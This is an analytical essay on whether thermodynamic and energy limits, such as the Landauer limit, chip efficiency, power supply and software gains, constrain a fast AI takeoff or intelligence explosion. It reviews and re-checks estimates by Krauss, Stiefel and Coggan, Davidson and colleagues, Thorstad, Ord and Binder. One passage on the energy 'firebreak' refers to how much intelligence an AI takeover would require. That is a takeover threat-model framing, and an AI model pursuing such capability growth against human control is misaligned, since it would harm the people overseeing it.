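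Thermodynamics limits how much computing the brain can do, but it cannot show which of these figures is right, because that depends on which details of a neuron matter for thinking. Open Philanthropy consulted physicists about this limit to learn how much computing power would be enough to match a person. Jess Riedel, like Bennett, regarded Landauer's principle as little more than a restatement of basic thermodynamics (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020), so there is little reason to think the brain escapes it. Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that computing systems generally erase about one bit per operation, and that the brain is very unlikely to do many floating-point operations for each bit it erases. If so, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 10^22 floating-point operations per second, and the true figure could be many orders of magnitude lower.

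### Would an efficient brain mean a slow takeoff?

Even if Cannell is right about synapses, his conclusion about takeoff requires the first human-level AI to be nearly as efficient as the brain. If that AI needed a thousand times the brain's power, its hardware could become a thousand times more efficient before it matched the brain.

An AI could also use more power than a brain does. Byrnes calculated that an AI using 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much power as a brain, would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replied that the world's power supply, which he put at just under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such AIs. That would limit the AI population, but 250 million tireless researchers would be many times the number of human scientists. Cannell agreed that chips would run short long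 before electricity did.

His own figures also allow minds much faster than ours. He estimates that an artificial brain as efficient as a biological one would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. The fastest version, packed into a skull, would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Spreading it out would make it easier to cool but lengthen its signal paths, so Yudkowsky's millionfold speed-up would be very hard to achieve. The thousandfold version would need about as much power as one rack of servers and would do a century of thinking in about five weeks.

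Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) rejects the idea that an AI could far surpass people within days or hours by rewriting its own code. Cannell still expects progress to continue past the human level, and in the discussion that followed he predicted smooth and transformative growth towards a singularity around 2048. The brain's efficiency is a reasonable argument against a sudden million-fold improvement in ordinary hardware, but a weak one against a takeoff that uses more machines, and it has no direct bearing on gains from software.

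### Does human-level AI need too much power?

In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from the brain's efficiency that thinking computers were a long way off, in a passage Sandberg quotes in full. Krauss estimated that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity used from all sources, while the brain needs about 10 watts. Closing that gap, a factor of 10^12, would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. Krauss doubted that it could happen at all without a fundamental change in how computers work.

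Sandberg first replies that efficiency had historically doubled every 1.57 years, not every three, which cuts the estimate from 120 years to 63. Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts also looks far too high. Sandberg mentions a median estimate of 10^18 floating-point operations per second for the brain, and a graphics processor of the time that used 0.04 nanojoules per operation. Together these imply 40 megawatts, 250,000 times less.

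His deeper objection is that an AI need not copy the firing of neurons. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour because they have to use a slow, general system that evolved for other purposes. Likewise, intelligence might need only the higher-level steps of thought, without the billions of neural events that produce them in a brain. The brain proves that 20 watts can be enough, but another design might need far more or far less. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

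Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach an even more pessimistic conclusion than Krauss. They estimate the power needed by a superintelligence as

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

Here E_brain is the brain's power, 12 watts, and f is the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 2.7 × 10^13. G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and s is the margin, which they set at 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Outdoing all 8 billion people would take 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Outdoing one person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan called this a "hard limit" in their preprint, but in the published version they say only that superintelligence is highly unlikely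 in the foreseeable future with current computer designs.

The results depend almost entirely on f, which is based on the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse cortex. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts. Dividing this by the brain's 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, but the paper gives 9 × 10^8, which is four times too high. It then multiplies by 30,000 because the simulation runs that many times slower than the brain. With the correct ratio, f is about 6.8 × 10^12 and the two results fall to 1.9 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^14 watts, which are still impossibly large.

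The comparison has a serious problem, because simulating a machine in detail takes far more work than the machine itself does. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator on a supercomputer would use vastly more energy than the calculator, but this would not show that supercomputers are bad at arithmetic. At the stated speed of 1,460 trillion operations per second, the brain simulation scaled up to a human brain would need about 4 × 10^23 operations for each second of thought. Under the Landauer limit, a 12-watt brain can erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits in that time. If Kaplan is right that an operation generally erases about one bit, the simulation does at least a hundred times as much computing as the brain could.

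Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine need not reproduce the brain's structure, but say it must do the same amount of computation, and they doubt that simplification could save more than a factor of a thousand. They give little evidence for either claim. Even a thousandfold saving, applied to the corrected figure, would reduce the power needed to outdo one person to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity. The factor of 8 billion is also doubtful, since an AI could start an intelligence explosion by outdoing a few thousand AI researchers.

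Actual AI systems need far less power than these estimates suggest. The largest AI data centres in 2026 are built for roughly a gigawatt, a ten-thousandth of Krauss's figure and about a millionth of Stiefel and Coggan's figure for outdoing one person. Each serves many users at once, with systems that can write complex software and prove research-level theorems. Stiefel and Coggan could answer that success in particular fields is not general intelligence, and no system yet outdoes people at everything. But they also expected current chips to be a barrier to general intelligence at any level, and they do not seem to have revised their estimate.

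Some language models may already use less energy per word than a brain. The Quantum Record reports an analysis of four models that used between 0.4 and 0.7 joules per token. Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about ten tokens per second, which is 2 joules per token for a brain running on 20 watts. The comparison is rough, because a brain does much besides produce words, and larger models use more energy. But training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly took 50 gigawatt-hours, about 10,000 times what a human brain uses in its first thirty years. The machine that Stiefel and Coggan describe for outdoing one person would use that much energy in a fifth of a second.

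## Estimates from existing chips and energy supply

Some estimates of headroom start from existing chips, because engineers know how much computing a chip does per joule, while nobody knows how much computing a brain does. The most complete is Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from Forethought. They estimate how far an intelligence explosion could raise effective compute by adding up the possible gains from better chips, more chips and better software. They call the note rough, and it sets aside human obstacles such as regulation.

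### Better chips

Davidson and colleagues start from chips that perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. They assume that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are erased because two numbers go in and one comes out, and a couple more are erased in the intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

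The gap is about the same for the newest chips. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre built from its Rubin chips at 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second for 8-bit training. That is 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for the whole site, or 6.6 orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

Ten erasures is a generous guess. If each of the 300 or so gates in an ordinary 8-bit multiplier erases one bit, the ceiling drops to 10^18 FLOP per joule and the gap to 5.2 orders of magnitude. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, suggests that an operation on N-bit numbers loses N bits if its internal circuit is reversible or, more realistically, N log N bits, which is 24 bits for 8-bit numbers. A chip could therefore reach Davidson and colleagues' ceiling only with mostly reversible circuits, although they present it as the limit for non-reversible computing.

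This assumption can move a forecast by decades. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, estimated when an Intel server processor's successors would reach the Landauer limit if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. They got 18 years if every transistor erases a bit at each computation, and 59 years if a 64-bit computation erases only 64 bits. (Their inputs actually give about 8 and 49 years, but the difference is still 41 years.)

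Present chip technology will probably stop improving long before the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors, can go. They counted the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

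Most of these inputs are uncertain. For example, a 4-bit operation might need from 30 to 3,000 switches, and each switch might use from 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from such ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. After adjusting for precision, they put this at 207 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023. Davidson and colleagues take their figure of two orders of magnitude from this result.

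NVIDIA's Rubin site achieves 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule in 4-bit training, which leaves room for about a 340-fold improvement. At 16 bits it achieves only 1.6 × 10^12, so much of its efficiency comes from using shorter numbers. Engineers cannot keep shortening them for long, because 4 bits can be halved only twice.

The remaining four orders of magnitude or so would need a different technology. Ho and colleagues left out optical connections, analog computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits.

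### More chips and more power

Total computing also depends on how much power the chips receive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the power for AI 300,000-fold, or by 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

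The figure for the Earth looks reasonable. The world uses roughly 3.5 terawatts of electricity, so AI's share was 3.5 to 10 gigawatts, and 300,000 times as much would be 1 to 3 petawatts (10^15 watts). *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the researcher Damon Binder, estimates that solar panels covering all land would produce 6 petawatts. AI would therefore need solar panels on up to half the Earth's land, which is physically possible, though people might not allow it.

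### Better software

The largest and least certain gain, about 13 orders of magnitude, comes from software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's brain performs 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. They assume that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, if training compute grew as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6's computations were about as useful as a brain's, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

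They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from optimal. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and evolution had to build the brain within biological constraints. This brings the total to 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. These are sensible reasons to expect some improvement, but they do not establish how much, and this step accounts for eight of the 13 orders of magnitude at the midpoint.

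The assumption that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP now looks about a hundred times too high. OpenAI does not seem to have published the figure, but it can be estimated from Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so twenty such runs a month come to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, the largest data centre of December 2025 would need about twenty years to reach 10^29 FLOP. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive said the company was training a new model at its first site in Abilene, Texas, and the tracking page *GPT 6* guesses that this was GPT-6. Three months of training at Lee's rate would take about 10^27 FLOP.

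With that figure, the gap between GPT-6 and human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three, and the software estimate falls to 11 (range 7 to 15). The gap would be wider if GPT-6 learned much less from its training than a person does in a lifetime.

The table gives the headroom from each source in orders of magnitude. Only the figures for the performance of existing chips and AI's electricity use come from measurements, and the electricity figure is rougher.

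| Source of growth | Davidson and colleagues | With 2026 figures | Most doubtful input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, within present technology | 2 | 2.5 | How small transistors and wires can get |
| Chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6.5 | 5.2 to 6.6 | Bits erased per FLOP |
| More chips, with power from Earth | 5 | 5 | Share of land and energy for AI |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | 14 | 14 | Whether anyone could build the collectors |
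| Software | 13 (9 to 17) | 11 (7 to 15) | How far learning can improve on the brain's |

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson et al., 2025) relates these numbers to ability using the rule of thumb that, in recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that rule, 13 orders of magnitude of software progress would produce roughly four such jumps, and better chips another two. The rule may well fail this far outside the range of data it is based on.

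### Why the Landauer limit does not cap software

A better program can do the same job with fewer erasures. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that starts at the top needs about 500,000 comparisons on average, while one that keeps halving the list needs about 20. The second program uses far less energy on the same chip, under the same physical limits.

A program can also erase fewer bits without taking fewer steps. Demaine and colleagues count the bits an algorithm erases, as well as its running time and memory. They modified a standard method for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network so that it takes about the same time and memory but erases fewer bits, by a factor of roughly the number of points. For a road map with 10,000 junctions, this lowers the Landauer minimum about ten-thousandfold. Present chips would save little energy this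 way, because they lose energy at every step whether or not it erases anything.

Every task may have some smallest possible number of erasures, but until someone finds it, the Landauer limit sets no ceiling on better software.

### How far reversible hardware has come

Reversible chips could in principle exceed the Landauer ceiling, but they are still at an early stage. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (May 2025), a group at MIT built prototypes in the 1990s, but the chips could not yet save energy in practice and funding ended. Michael Frank, who joined the group as a student, now works at Vaire Computing, a company that hopes to sell a reversible chip. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley calculated in 2022 how the heat from a reversible computer falls as the machine runs more slowly.

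Commercial chips have already used a partial version of the idea. According to Demaine and colleagues, AMD processors from 2012 onwards recycled energy in the clock circuit, which cut their energy use by 24%.

AI is well suited to slow chips because many processors can share the work. If heat per step falls in proportion to speed, as in Bennett's model of reversible computing, ten times as many chips running at a tenth of the speed would do the same work for a tenth of the energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At these prices, replacing one chip with ten slower ones would save about $2,700 in electricity but add $270,000 in chips. Reversible computing would make more sense if chips became much cheaper or power much scarcer, and an intelligence explosion might cause either.

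### Is energy a firebreak?

Some people see the Landauer limit as a "firebreak" against a fast takeoff. They argue that an AI slightly better than humans could become far better only by using more computing, which takes more energy on ordinary computers. Since power stations take years to build, the AI could not improve by orders of magnitude in hours or weeks. Under this view, AI could still transform the world within several years, and supporters accept that practical reversible computers would defeat the argument.

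Critics reply that the physics is the only solid part of the argument and contributes very little to the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on assumptions about how AI systems learn, how efficient their training already is and how much intelligence a takeover requires, all more doubtful than Landauer's principle. The chip figures support the critics, since a data centre with a fixed power supply could do about four million times as much computing before it reached the ceiling that Davidson and colleagues calculate.

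The energy constraint on AI today comes from existing chips and power stations, not from the Landauer limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the yearly improvement in hardware efficiency at about 40%. If both figures describe the same machines, the remaining growth, about 1.9-fold, came from using more power. An AI that could improve only by adding hardware would therefore have to wait for chips and power stations to be built, while one that found better training methods could improve without waiting for them.

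A related argument assumes diminishing returns, with each small gain in intelligence taking ten times as much power as the last. Further progress would then take too much power before AI got very far ahead of people. But even at that rate, improving chip efficiency by 6.5 orders of magnitude would allow six such gains without any extra power. Better algorithms can also change the rate.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more careful case for slow growth. He notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that dense circuits overheat and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Engineers may get round these obstacles, but he expects growth to slow while they try. He also stresses bottlenecks. If AI cannot speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, however much AI speeds up the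 rest.

Thorstad's third point is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. The philosopher Toby Ord replies in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the scale. Bottlenecks seem to be a stronger objection because they do not depend on how one scores intelligence. Thorstad claims only that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not produced strong enough evidence for such fast growth, not that it is impossible.

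### How soon chips could reach the limit

A gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude is about 22 doublings. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles roughly every two years, so chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 43 years. If AI made progress ten times faster, they would reach it in a little over four. The 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues expect from present technology would take about 15 years at 40% a year, or 18 months at the faster rate.

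The tenfold speed-up is only an assumption. It does not yet appear in the hardware figures, and it would be hard to sustain. Thorstad cites a finding that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, also a period of 43 years. If the next 22 doublings get harder at the same pace, making them ten times as fast would eventually take 180 times the present research effort. A large population of AI researchers might supply that much thinking.

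Factories are harder to speed up. Twenty-two doublings in just over four years is about one every ten weeks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about three months to train a leading AI model, many months to bring new chip technology into production and years to build a new factory. Each generation of chips would therefore have to bring several doublings at once, unless AI also shortened these delays. Software has the shortest delays, and they give even odds that software improvements alone could make progress accelerate.

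Ord shows that such delays also prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. The equations that produce infinite capability treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds that take time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite.

Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the rounds last two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite.

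Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast exponential rate and finally level off. Unlike the theorem of Jafari and colleagues, this result doesn't depend on an assumption about power. But it does little to rule out a fast takeoff. Ord notes that AI research running only ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

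### How fast the energy supply could grow

An intelligence explosion that needed more power would depend on how quickly machines could build power plants. Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It knows of only one public study that examines that difficulty with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on energy.

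*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with existing methods. Energy is the tightest constraint. A solar panel now takes about a year to generate as much energy as making it used, and until then it adds no net energy to the supply for building more panels.

Binder's series also describes a much lighter solar power system, built to last one year instead of twenty-five. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After allowing for factories and manufacturing delays, Binder finds the system could double every 16 days. The design needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so it is better evidence of what is physically possible than of what will happen.

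Energy use would have to double just over eight times to grow from the 18 terawatts the world uses now to the 6 petawatts available from all land. That would take about eight years at one doubling a year, or four and a half months at one every 16 days. Growth would start more slowly in either case, because today's economy produces too few of the machines and metals needed.

Energy might not remain the tightest constraint. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could hold growth back, since they need longer supply chains and more complex factories. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until companies build new factories.
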